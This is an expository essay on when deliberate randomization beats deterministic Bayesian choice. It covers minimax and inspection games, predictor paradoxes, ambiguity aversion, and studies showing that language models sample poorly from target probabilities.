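# When an AI designer or agent should deliberately randomize despite Bayesian arguments

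## Why a Bayesian agent never gains by randomizing, and what that assumes

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number to how good each outcome would be, then takes the action with the highest expected value. Such an agent therefore never does better, in expectation, by choosing at random. Yet medical researchers randomly assign patients to treatments, game theorists recommend randomizing between moves, and programmers put random steps into learning algorithms and into proposed safety measures for AI systems. Either these people gain nothing by randomizing, or their situations differ from the one the theory describes.

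*Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) opens with a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty crossing. Driving through would save time and fuel, but a patrol officer may be watching. The *states* are the facts the driver does not control, here "officer" and "no officer". The *actions* are to stop or to skip the stop. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an action's outcome is in a given state. The driver's *prior* is the set of probabilities the driver assigns to the states before new evidence arrives. Icard puts the chance of an officer at 0.1 and the loss from a ticket at 20. Suppose also that stopping has a utility of −1.1 in either state. Skipping yields −20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its *expected utility*, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, is −2. The driver should stop, since −1.1 is better than −2.

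The driver could instead flip a coin to decide. This is a *mixed strategy*, a set of probabilities over actions from which the agent draws the action it takes. A fair coin gives an expected utility of −1.55, halfway between the values for stopping and skipping. A coin that lands on "stop" with probability r gives −2 + 0.9r, which is largest at r = 1, meaning the driver always stops. Stopping and skipping would tie only if the chance of an officer were 0.055, and then every coin would give that same expected utility too.

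The general proof is no longer than the example. Write p(s) for the prior probability of state s, U(a, s) for the utility of action a in state s, and δ(a) for the probability with which the mixed strategy δ takes action a. Then

EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a).

The expected utility of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its actions. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so taking the best of those actions for certain does at least as well. The mixed strategy matches that action only when every action it might take is equally good.

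If an agent observes something before it acts, the same argument applies in each situation it might observe, using its updated probabilities. A stochastic policy, which maps each observed situation to probabilities over actions, therefore never beats the best deterministic rule. The argument also covers plans with many steps. Icard notes that a diner who wants to try new dishes before settling on a favorite has some best plan for exploring the menu, given the diner's prior, and that this plan doesn't require randomizing.

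Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes the same result in terms of information. An agent that chooses a mixed strategy chooses to know less about its own action than it could, and a classical agent never gives up expected utility to avoid free information. Zollman also requires the coin to be uncorrelated with the states. A coin that tended to land on "skip" when no officer was about would help the driver, but only by giving information about the officer.

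Several of the theory's best-known defenders drew strong conclusions from this. Savage (1962), in *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, wrote that "an ideal subjectivist would not need randomization at all". The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, held that for every randomized method there is a nonrandomized one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, found it "difficult to accept" that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip. Yudkowsky was the bluntest, writing that "randomness hath no power" in *Worse Than Random* (2008).

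Yudkowsky's example is a push-button lock with 20 numbers and four steps, which gives 160,000 combinations. A program that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, while one that enters random combinations will need 160,000 tries on average. A program that works through the combinations in order needs only about 80,000 on average because it never repeats itself, so randomness doesn't deserve the credit for the improvement over 0-0-0-0. Yudkowsky expects that wherever noise seems to help, it is improving on a bad fixed rule and a good one would do better. He makes exceptions for adversaries and for cases where using all one's knowledge takes more computation than it is worth.

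Savage was less categorical than the quotation suggests. He added that randomization is presumably needed because actual people are imperfect, being vague about their probabilities and tempted to deceive themselves, and perhaps because an investigation usually concerns more than one person. A year earlier, he had rejected the conclusion that randomization has no value for statistics, saying that it "does not sound right; and it is not right". *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane and Seidenfeld, 1990) quotes the earlier remark and calls the matter a long-standing puzzle for Bayesian theory.

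### What the proof assumes

The algebra is beyond dispute, but a given agent may not meet its four conditions: the agent has a prior that it accepts, nothing in the world responds to how the agent chooses, the agent can carry out any rule it settles on, and only the expected value of outcomes counts.

The proof ranks actions by the agent's own probabilities, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose the driver puts the chance of an officer at 0.01 when the true frequency is 0.1. The driver expects −0.2 from skipping and −1.1 from stopping, and so skips, at a true average of −2. A fair coin would have averaged −1.55, and stopping would have been better still, but the driver could not have known this from its own probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees little to an agent with a misspecified prior, one that gives the truth too little probability or none. Other agents have no single prior.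 Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, imagines two people walking home who disagree about which branch of a fork to take. They have no shared opinion as a pair, although each has a definite one, and Savage allows that they may reasonably flip a coin.

The proof assumes that nothing responds to how the agent chooses, so the term p(s) is the same whatever δ is. If officers study how drivers behave and post themselves accordingly, the term becomes p(s | δ), the probability of the state given the strategy. The sum is then no longer a plain average over actions, and the proof no longer applies. A familiar example is rock-paper-scissors against someone who will learn your strategy before moving. Yudkowsky accepts this exception too, and *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), a companion essay, adds that playing randomly does not win more than a third of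 such games and only prevents the opponent from winning more than a third.

The proof assumes that the agent can carry out any rule, which is easy to overlook because writing a rule down takes no memory. A driver who will pass many stop signs and wants to skip a set number of them has to remember how many they have passed. Without that memory, the only deterministic rules the driver can follow are "always stop" and "always skip". Some deterministic rule does as well as randomizing, according to the proof, but the agent may be unable to execute it.

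Finally, the proof takes for granted that the value of a strategy is its expected utility. Icard states the general condition. Let V be any way of scoring strategies, and call V *convex* if a mixture never scores above the corresponding average of the scores of its parts:

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂).

Randomizing never helps if V is convex. Expected utility is convex because it is linear in the probabilities. Anyone who wants to show that randomizing is strictly better must therefore use a non-convex V and explain why an agent should care about it.

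Icard argues that two rationales for randomizing survive. The first is that an agent that has run out of time to think should take the best-looking option it has found, even if that option involves a random draw. A football player about to take a penalty, for example, cannot work out a trustworthy probability for which way the goalkeeper will dive, but choosing a side at random gives an even chance of picking the right one. Icard calls this rationale "banal but unassailable". The second is finite memory, and it holds even for an agent that can work out the best course of action without effort. A small randomizing machine can produce some patterns of behavior that no deterministic machine of the same size can produce, even if that deterministic machine is chosen at random.

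This scheme does not cover opponents who respond to the agent's choice. Icard excludes them at the start by assuming that the agent's choice has no causal effect on the state, because randomizing is often trivially useful when it does. Opponents who predict well without observing anything are still covered, and Icard treats them as one more obstacle to forming a prior.

The memory argument is hard to resist because it is a theorem. The argument from lack of time is weaker than it sounds. Its rule, "take the best-looking option", could just as readily recommend a fixed action, so it supports randomizing only when something else makes the random option look best, and that reason differs from case to case. Neither argument quite fits a designer who has plenty of time and a usable prior but wants a guarantee of safety that doesn't depend on the prior being right.

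### What a guarantee is worth

The *worst-case guarantee* of an option is its lowest average yield in any state of the world, where the average is over the option's own random draws. According to a comment in *Can noise have power?* (2014), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, computer scientists normally take the worst case to be the one chosen by an adversary that knows everything except the bits designated random. The adversary may know the probabilities, but it has to fix the state before it sees the draw.

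Zollman's example of a traveler shows how randomizing can raise the worst-case expected utility. The traveler chooses between a short itinerary with a tight connection and a long, safe one. The short trip is worth 1 if the first flight is on time and 0 if it is late. Zollman doesn't specify the other two utilities. Here, the long trip is assumed to be worth 0.2 if the first flight would have been on time, since the traveler will brood over the wasted hours, and 0.6 if it would have been late. The table also includes a mixed strategy that books the short trip with probability 2/7.

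| Option | First flight on time | First flight late | Worst-case guarantee | Expected utility, 20% chance of delay | Expected utility, 50% chance of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short trip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Long trip | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Short with probability 2/7 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The draw guarantees more than twice as much as any single booking can, but under almost any prior its expected utility is lower than that of the best single booking. A traveler who trusts the 20% figure loses 0.37 by drawing, and one who thinks delay as likely as not loses 0.07. The loss is zero only when the chance of delay is 4/7, where all three options tie. This is consistent with the proof, since in each column of expected utilities a fixed booking does at least as well as the draw.

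Randomizing helps here because the two bookings fail in different states. At the stop sign, stopping loses 1.1 in either state and skipping can lose 20, so any chance of skipping raises the worst-case expected loss. An agent that cares only about the worst case should still stop every time.

Considering only the worst case is a poor general policy. Savage gives the example of a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Throwing it away loses 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome throws the ladder away, and no test result short of certainty changes that. If the tests leave a one in a hundred chance of a defect, using the ladder has an expected value of 0.89 and discarding it −1, so choosing the guarantee gives up 1.89 in expected value. Savage thought this absurd. He preferred to measure loss as the shortfall from the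 best act available in each state, which removes the absurdity in this example but is still a worst-case rule. It is sensible to treat a guarantee as something an agent gets by giving up expected value, and even a rough prior helps to estimate how much.

### Four questions to ask of a random draw

The proof is no objection to breaking ties at random, since any way of choosing is as good as another, or to fair lotteries, since people value the draw for its own sake. We can set both aside. For every other use of chance, four questions distinguish a useful draw from one that a fixed rule could replace.

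1. Which of the proof's assumptions fails?
2. What protection is lost if a fixed schedule with the same frequencies replaces the draw?
3. What worst-case guarantee does the draw buy, and at what cost in expected value?
4. Is the draw unpredictable to anyone who might exploit it, and binding once made?

The second question uses the *same-frequency test*, which replaces the coin with a fixed schedule that books each itinerary equally often. Suppose the traveler makes the trip seven times and books the short itinerary on trips one and four. If the first flight is late on exactly those two trips, the traveler averages 0.14 a trip, whereas a fresh draw each time would have guaranteed an average of 0.43. The schedule therefore loses the guarantee, but whether that matters depends on what could make the delays match the schedule. An opponent could, and so could a pattern the traveler has overlooked,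 such as a crowded airport every third day. If nothing of the kind is plausible, the schedule is as good as the coin, and the benefit came from booking a mixture of trips. An agent that cannot count its trips cannot follow the schedule, so the answer is different for it. A choice made only once has no schedule of its own, but the test still applies across the many users or copies of a system that face the same choice.

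How unpredictable a random draw must be depends on its purpose. Icard observes that fooling an adversary requires unpredictability, while assigning subjects in an experiment only requires that the draws be uncorrelated with the subjects' traits. For search problems, *Worse Than Random* points out that an ordinary pseudo-random generator, which is deterministic, does as well as thermal noise; programmers tune the probabilities rather than look for better noise. Against an adversary, the bits must be secret. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky imagines copying a string of truly random bits, using one copy to make the algorithm's choices and giving the other to the adversary. The algorithm then loses its improved guarantee, even though its choices are as random as before.

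It matters whether the draw is binding, because an agent that values the guarantee has a reason to go back on the result. Zollman gives the traveler a range of priors, with the chance of delay anywhere between 20% and 70%, and has her rank options by their lowest expected utility within that range. This is a form of ambiguity aversion, the preference for options that do well under every prior in a set. With the utilities above, the draw scores 0.43, the short trip 0.30 and the long trip 0.28. If a friend makes the draw and reports "short", the traveler now has an option worth only 0.30 to her and would like to draw again. The same would happen with "long". A Bayesian who draws only when indifferent never has this regret. Any other agent needs some way of being held to the result, or it can keep redrawing until it chooses to stop. Aumann treats an irrevocable commitment as one more action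 the agent can choose, but this assumes some mechanism that makes the commitment irrevocable, which a coin alone does not provide.

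## Choosing against an opponent who predicts or reacts

The Bayesian proof does not cover opponents who adjust to the agent's strategy. Game theory gives a method for choosing a strategy against them. The simplest example is *matching pennies*. Ann and Bob each put a penny on the table, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the coins match, Ann wins Bob's penny. Otherwise, Bob wins hers.

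Suppose Ann plays heads with probability p. She averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if Bob plays heads and 1 − 2p if he plays tails. If Bob knows p, he will pick the side that is worse for her. Her worst-case average is highest at p = 1/2, where she averages 0 whatever Bob does. At p = 0.75, Bob would always play tails, and Ann would lose three games in four, for an average of −0.5. By the same reasoning, Bob should play each side half the time. These two strategies therefore form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

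The same method solves any game in which each player has two moves and no pair of fixed moves is stable. Each player chooses the probabilities that make the opponent's two moves equally good for the opponent. Oddly, a player's probabilities therefore depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own, which matters whenever the stakes are unequal.

### How often to inspect

An inspector has to decide how often to check that a company obeys a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the uses of models of this decision. In this invented example, the inspector loses 2 units by inspecting, undetected cheating does 30 units of harm, and the inspector loses 12 units in total when an inspection catches cheating.

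| | Company complies | Company cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | Inspector −2, company 0 | Inspector −12, company −40 |
| Don't inspect | Inspector 0, company 0 | Inspector −30, company +10 |

If the inspector inspects with probability p, cheating earns the company 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p on average. That falls to zero at p = 0.2, so the inspector needs to inspect one time in five. In general, the rate is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the company cheats with probability q, the inspector loses 2 + 10q on average by inspecting and 30q by not inspecting. These are equal at q = 0.1. So when the two sides choose at the same time, the company still cheats one time in ten, and the inspector loses 3 on average. Doubling the harm from undetected cheating wouldn't change the inspection rate, but would cut the cheating rate to 4%. Doubling the penalty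 would cut the inspection rate to 11%.

The inspector does much better by announcing the rate first and sticking to it. At a rate slightly above 20%, the company prefers to comply, and the inspector's only loss comes from the inspections themselves, about 0.4 on average. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. Part of the reduction in loss comes from commitment alone, since an inspector who commits to inspecting every time loses only 2. Randomizing reduces the loss further, to about 0.4. A fixed schedule with the same frequency would not do this, because a company that knew it would be inspected only every fifth time would cheat the other four, and the inspector would lose 24.4 on average.

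The 20% rate also depends on the inspector knowing how much the company would gain by cheating. If the gain is actually 15, deterring the company takes a rate of 27%. At 20%, the company would cheat every time, costing the inspector 26.4. Setting the rate too high costs much less. A 40% rate costs 0.8 and deters any company that would gain less than about 26.

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and von Stengel solves this version too. Suppose there are three periods, one visit, and a company that plans to cheat once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if the inspector catches it. The company can see when the inspector has used the visit. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/3 if the visit is still unused, and in the third if it is unused by then. The overall probabilities are 1/4,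 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets the largest share because an early visit leaves the company free to cheat afterwards. Against this strategy the company can average at most 1/2, whereas it could gain 1 if it knew the date in advance. Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's probabilities stay the same however many times the company means to cheat, so the inspector can follow them without knowing what happened in periods with no visit.

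### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game, one in which whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many moves has a value that each side can secure by randomizing. Let Aᵢⱼ be what the row player receives when that player makes move i and the column player makes move j, and let x and y be the two players' probabilities over their moves. The row player's average payoff is xᵀAy = Σᵢⱼ xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ, and the theorem states that

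maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy = minᵧ maxₓ xᵀAy = v.

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee after announcing x and letting the opponent reply. The right side is the least the column player can hold the row player to after announcing y. Because the two sides are equal, announcing the probabilities first does not hurt a player, although announcing a fixed move does. If Ann and Bob could use only fixed moves in matching pennies, Ann could guarantee only −1 and Bob could hold her only to +1. If they can mix their moves, both figures are 0.

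For a game with many moves, a computer can find x by making v as large as possible subject to Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every opposing move j. It needs to check only the opponent's single moves because, once x is fixed, the Bayesian proof applies to the opponent, who can do no better by mixing than by playing the best single reply.

Zollman cautions that this safety property is specific to zero-sum games, and that maximizing one's minimum payoff in other games can hurt both players. In the inspection game, for example, inspecting every time gives the inspector the smallest worst-case loss, 12. The 20% inspection rate works because the company acts in its own interest, but would fail against a company determined to do damage whatever the penalty.

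### What the opponent knows

Whether Ann has a reason to toss a coin depends on what Bob knows when he moves. The table shows her average winnings in three cases. In the top row, where Bob knows nothing about her method, she thinks there is a 60% chance he will play heads.

| What Bob knows | Ann always plays heads | Heads with probability 0.75 | Fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
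| Her probabilities | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The result of her draw | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Bob knows nothing, Ann can treat his move like any other unknown state, and by flipping a coin she loses the advantage of her hunch. She might still want to flip it if she were averse to ambiguity. If Bob sees the result, no choice of probabilities helps. In Zollman's example, a poker player whose mannerisms reveal a bluff gains nothing by having decided at random to bluff. Ann needs to be unpredictable only when Bob knows or can learn the probabilities but not the result.

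Even then, she can know her own move in advance as long as Bob can't predict it. Zollman describes a simplified poker game, adapted from a 1949 analysis by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell, in which a fixed rule is enough. Each player antes $1 and receives a card with a number between 0 and 1. The responder's card is face up, and only the bettor sees the bettor's card. The bettor may bet $2, and the responder then calls or folds. If the face-up card is 0.6, the bettor should bet with every higher card and bluff with a third of the lower ones. The bettor could choose when to bluff at random, or could always bet below 0.2 and never between 0.2 and 0.6. The responder can't exploit this fixed rule even by knowing it, because the deal already supplies the randomness. The game theorist John Harsanyi generalized the point to games in which each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only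 that player knows. Each player can then have a definite best move and still look random to the other.

### Best replies and equilibria

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected to game theory's search for "solution concepts". They proposed a Bayesian alternative in which players treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain event, assign probabilities to it based on what they know about the opponent, and make the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock 36% of the time and the other moves 32% each should always play paper, which gains 0.04 a game on average, while random play gains nothing. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, credits Kadane and Larkey with pointing out that rational players may reason this way without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

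Players also have little reason to stay in the equilibrium. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann does equally well whatever she plays. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, thinks it strange that a mixed strategy should count as rational in a theory where each move in it, and any other lottery over those moves, is also rational.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were discarding the important information that the players are rational and expect one another to be rational. He added that equilibrium theory can help players form sensible expectations even when they expect less than full rationality.

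Experiments suggest that following Kadane and Larkey's advice can increase a player's winnings. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play an unequal version of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match. Column chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. The player who succeeds gets twice a base amount and the other gets the base amount, except that Row gets eight times the base amount for matching on Top and Left. Column's prizes follow the usual rule, so in equilibrium Row should still toss a fair coin. But Foster (2026) reports in *Do Language Models Mix?* that 96% of the people playing Row chose Top. A Column player who foresaw this and always chose Right would average 1.96 times the base amount, compared with 1.85 for one who played the equilibrium mixture.

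Best replies are less safe against an opponent who is also studying you. In Icard's penalty kick example, a goalkeeper who has seen three shots go right expects a fourth, then realizes that the kicker will expect this and go left, then realizes that the kicker may have foreseen that too. Zollman describes how the professional poker player Annie Duke found that her opponent Erik Seidel adapted to her play faster than she could adapt to his. She stopped trying to outguess him, played to minimize her maximum loss, and won. One match proves little, but her reasoning was sound, and a Bayesian can endorse it. If Duke believes that Seidel will work out her habits, her probabilities for his play depend on the strategy she picks, and she maximizes expected utility by randomizing.

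I think Kadane and Larkey are right that playing well means having beliefs about this particular opponent.

Those beliefs should include Harsanyi's information, which matters most when the opponent forecasts at least as well as the player. Against a weaker or more rigid opponent, the equilibrium mixture wins less than a best reply would.

### Predictors who move first

Some opponents commit early and observe nothing, but predict well. In *Death in Damascus*, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you learn that Death has an appointment with you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. He chose the city in advance by predicting where you would be, and his predictions are almost always right. *Causal decision theory* rates an action by what it would cause. Your choice can't change which city he chose, so the theory uses the same probability that he will be in Aleppo for every action.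 *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had chosen it, so that probability changes with the action.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats the problem as a zero-sum game in which meeting Death has a utility of −100 and missing him has a utility of 0. If a causal decision theorist settles on Damascus, that is evidence that Death is there, so Aleppo looks better, and settling on Aleppo has the reverse effect. Harper therefore restricts the choice to *ratifiable* options. An option is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility on the assumption that you have chosen it. Neither city is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin is, and it guarantees an average of −50 wherever Death waits. If staying in Damascus is worth an extra 5 because your mother lives there, the fair coin is still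 best, at −47.5. Harper assumes that Death can foresee which mixture you choose but not how the draw comes out, like a Bob who knows Ann's probabilities.

In 2014, Arif Ahmed used the coin to object to causal decision theory. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out Ahmed's version in detail. Survival is worth 10, and a merchant sells tosses of an unpredictable coin for a small fee, Δ. Let x be your probability that Death is in Aleppo. Going there is worth 10(1 − x), staying is worth 10x, and the coin is worth 5 − Δ. One of the two cities is always worth at least 5, so causal decision theory never recommends buying the toss. This is the same argument as the Bayesian proof, with x held fixed. Yet people who buy the toss survive half the time, while those who don't almost always die.

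Harper's rule doesn't help here because of the fee. If you assume that you will toss, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so walking straight to Aleppo gives you the same chance of survival without the fee. No option is ratifiable. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that a ratifiable option always exists if randomizing carries no fee or other burden and if the evidence from choosing a mixture is just the weighted average of the evidence from choosing each of its parts. A predictor who penalizes randomizing violates the second condition. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, you are not going to pick, but always uses the red box if it foresees that you will randomize. Choosing red makes blue look better, while choosing blue or randomizing makes red look better, so no option is ratifiable. Harper dismissed cases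 without a ratifiable option as pathological. Halpern disagrees, because randomizing takes mental effort and is therefore often a burden.

Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, a reply that borrows Ahmed's title, defends causal decision theory by arguing that something must break the tie for an agent who stays undecided, and that this tie-break works like a free coin. If Death can foresee neither the tie-break nor the merchant's coin, the undecided agent averages 5 and the agent who pays averages 5 − Δ. If Death can foresee both, everyone scores 0. Ahmed's objection works only if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz concedes that causal decision theory then endorses no choice at all, though tossing is the best of the unstable options. Lu argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death could foresee one and not the other. Levinstein and Soares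 (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, instead propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. If Death makes his forecast by modeling that procedure, paying a small fee for the coin makes sense.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent can commit to the coin before Death makes his forecast. The commitment then affects the forecast, so even under causal decision theory the agent should pay any fee below 5. A designer who fixes a system's strategy before opponents start to study it is usually in this position.

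### Carrying out the draw

Committing early helps only if the agent then abides by the draw. This is easy in matching pennies, because both moves are equally good at equilibrium. The inspector is more tempted to ignore the draw, because if the announced rate has persuaded the company to comply, every inspection looks like a waste of 2. An inspector who draws again whenever the result is "inspect", and accepts the second result, inspects only 4% of the time, and cheating then earns the company 8 on average. The inspector can avoid this by recording each result and having someone who gains nothing from skipped inspections do the draw.

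The result of the draw also has to stay hidden until the agent acts, so it is safest to draw as late as possible, from a source whose next output the opponent can't predict from its past outputs and settings. However, secrecy protects only the agent's average outcome, and an opponent who can keep trying will eventually meet a favorable draw.

A language model is a poor tool for making the random draw, even though it produces text by random sampling. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests for each probability. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it gave that answer 2% of the time. When they asked for "1" just over 50% of the time, it almost always answered "1". Setting the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's word choices vary, to its maximum made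 essentially no difference, and seven other models behaved similarly. In a gene-matching task, the models correctly worked out that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never answered "A".

Foster found the same failure in six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across nine target probabilities, the models' answer frequencies missed the targets by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A program that always gave the likelier answer, and split its answers evenly when the target was 50%, would miss by 15.4 points. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned random numbers, the error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce.

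Showing the models their earlier choices corrected some of the frequencies but didn't make the choices unpredictable. With a target of 50%, five of the six models came close to an even split by switching answers on 80 to 99% of consecutive turns, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would usually win. All 48 of the ten-choice sequences from one model, Gemma 4, contained exactly five of each answer. With independent coin tosses, about 12 of the 48 would.

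Foster also had the models play Goeree and Holt's game. When the prize was largest and they had no random-number tool, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, much as people had. Many of the replies that Foster read computed the equilibrium mixture correctly and then argued for a single move. Offering the tool helped only the models that used it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal, but in only 7% when Row's prize was larger. Even when the tool was available, an opponent who had studied past replies could earn roughly 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. An opponent may also be able to use what it learns from one copy of a model against other copies.

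Foster recommends specifying the probabilities, when they are known, as well as supplying a random number generator. In these experiments, the model still made the final choice of move, whatever number it had drawn. A stricter setup would have a separate program draw the number and make the corresponding move.

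## When the prior cannot be trusted

Suppose an agent has no probabilities it trusts but, unlike in the games above, nobody wants it to lose. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls each, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bettor chooses an urn and a color, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that color. Most of the people Ellsberg questioned didn't care which color they bet on, but they preferred the urn with the known ratio for either color.

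No prior fits a preference for the known urn when betting on red and also when betting on black. Someone with both preferences must think that the unknown urn gives each color less than half the time, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

Howard Raiffa replied that people who prefer the known urn should bet on the unknown urn and let a fair coin choose the color. If a fraction r of the balls is red, the chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r), which is one half whatever r is. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) put only 49 winning balls in the known urn. Betting by coin flip then wins 50% of the time and the known urn 49%, so anyone who still picks the known urn is turning down a better bet. Ellsberg had partly conceded this, noting that his subjects could not choose their color freely and that a coin flip might change their answers if they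 could.

Raiffa was defending Savage's theory, and according to Ellsberg he thought people with these preferences might just need more drill in its axioms. A Bayesian with a single prior for the urn gains nothing from the coin, which helps only a person who can't or won't settle on one.

### Choosing by the worst prior in a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave such a person the rule that the traveler in the first section followed. It scores each option f by its lowest expected utility over a set C of priors:

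V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The agent picks the option with the highest score. Suppose C contains every chance of red from 0.3 to 0.7, and winning is worth 1. Betting on red scores 0.3, betting on black scores 0.3, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them scores 0.5. V is not convex, because a mixture can score higher than both of its parts, so it does not meet Icard's condition under which randomizing never helps.

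Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences. One of them, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. Another weakens the usual independence condition. Mixing two options with the same sure prospect must not reverse a preference between them, but mixing them with the same uncertain prospect can, because that prospect may offset the risks of one option and not the other. Anyone whose preferences meet these two conditions and three routine ones behaves as if applying the rule to some set of priors. If the set contains every possible prior, the rule becomes the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended for cases with no known prior. Nature then takes the opponent's role in the minimax theorem, although it is not actually adversarial.

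The theorem does not specify how large C should be, and the case for the coin depends on its size. If the chance of red lies between 0.55 and 0.9, betting on red guarantees 0.55 and the coin only 0.5, so the agent should not randomize despite being very unsure about the urn. If the range runs from 0.45 to 0.8, red guarantees only 0.45 and the coin is better. The coin therefore gives the better guarantee only when the agent is unsure which color is the better bet. Even then, if 70 of the balls are in fact red, using the coin instead of betting on red loses a fifth of the prize on average.

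A player can sometimes hedge without a coin. A player who is allowed to put half the stake on each color collects $50 for certain. A player who will draw from the same urn many times, returning the ball each time, can alternate between red and black and expect to win half the bets whatever the ratio. That fixed schedule passes the same-frequency test as long as the contents of the urn don't change in step with it. A player needs Raiffa's coin for a single bet that can't be divided.

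### Whether the urn is settled before the coin lands

The coin guarantees one half only if r, the fraction of red balls, is the same after heads and after tails. Suppose heads means "bet red", tails means "bet black", and r can differ between the two. In the worst case, r is 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, so the guarantee falls to 0.3. An agent also gets 0.3 if it scores each bet by its own worst prior and then averages the scores. An agent that averages first and then looks for the worst prior treats the urn as fixed, with the same r whichever way the coin lands.

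| What is settled before the coin lands | Worst case | Guaranteed chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fraction of red balls | ½r + ½(1 − r) for any r | 0.5 |
| Only whether the fraction lies in 0.3–0.5 or in 0.5–0.7 | ½(0.3) + ½(0.5) | 0.4 |
| Nothing | ½(0.3) + ½(0.3) | 0.3 |

The middle row illustrates the model in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020). In this model, the agent believes that nature picks a set of priors before the agent moves and a prior from that set afterwards, so flipping a coin removes only part of the ambiguity.

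Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework mixes options separately in each state, which amounts to drawing the ball from the urn and then tossing the coin. In *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) observe that this order makes no difference to an agent with one prior but rules out some plausible choices by ambiguity-averse agents. They build a theory in which the coin toss comes first. In *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion*, Klibanoff (2001) had found that some arguments against hedging with a coin are flawed because they assume preferences that do not treat the coin as independent of the state.

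Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and describe agents who dislike an early coin toss. They imagine someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and can bet on either city reaching 20°C. If a coin picks the city before the weather is known, the bettor has to think about two unfamiliar climates and still ends up with an uncertain bet. In their model, the agent can narrow its set of priors by mental effort, but it must use the same narrowed set for both bets. Both cities can be cold, whereas red and black can't both lose in Raiffa's example, so tossing a coin between the cities would be a poor hedge whatever the order. Akita and Nakamura accept that early randomization doesn't have the same special role with a two-color urn.

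The top row of the table seems right for a real urn filled yesterday, because the coin flip does not change the colors of the balls. The lower rows matter when something about the world is still undecided at the time of the draw and could depend on the result.

### The wish to flip again

Even if the urn is fixed, an ambiguity-averse agent will want to abandon the coin's result, as the traveler did. In the version with 49 winning balls, it values flipping the coin at 0.5, the known urn at 0.49 and a bet on either single color at 0.3. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that it could keep flipping forever or end up choosing the known urn.

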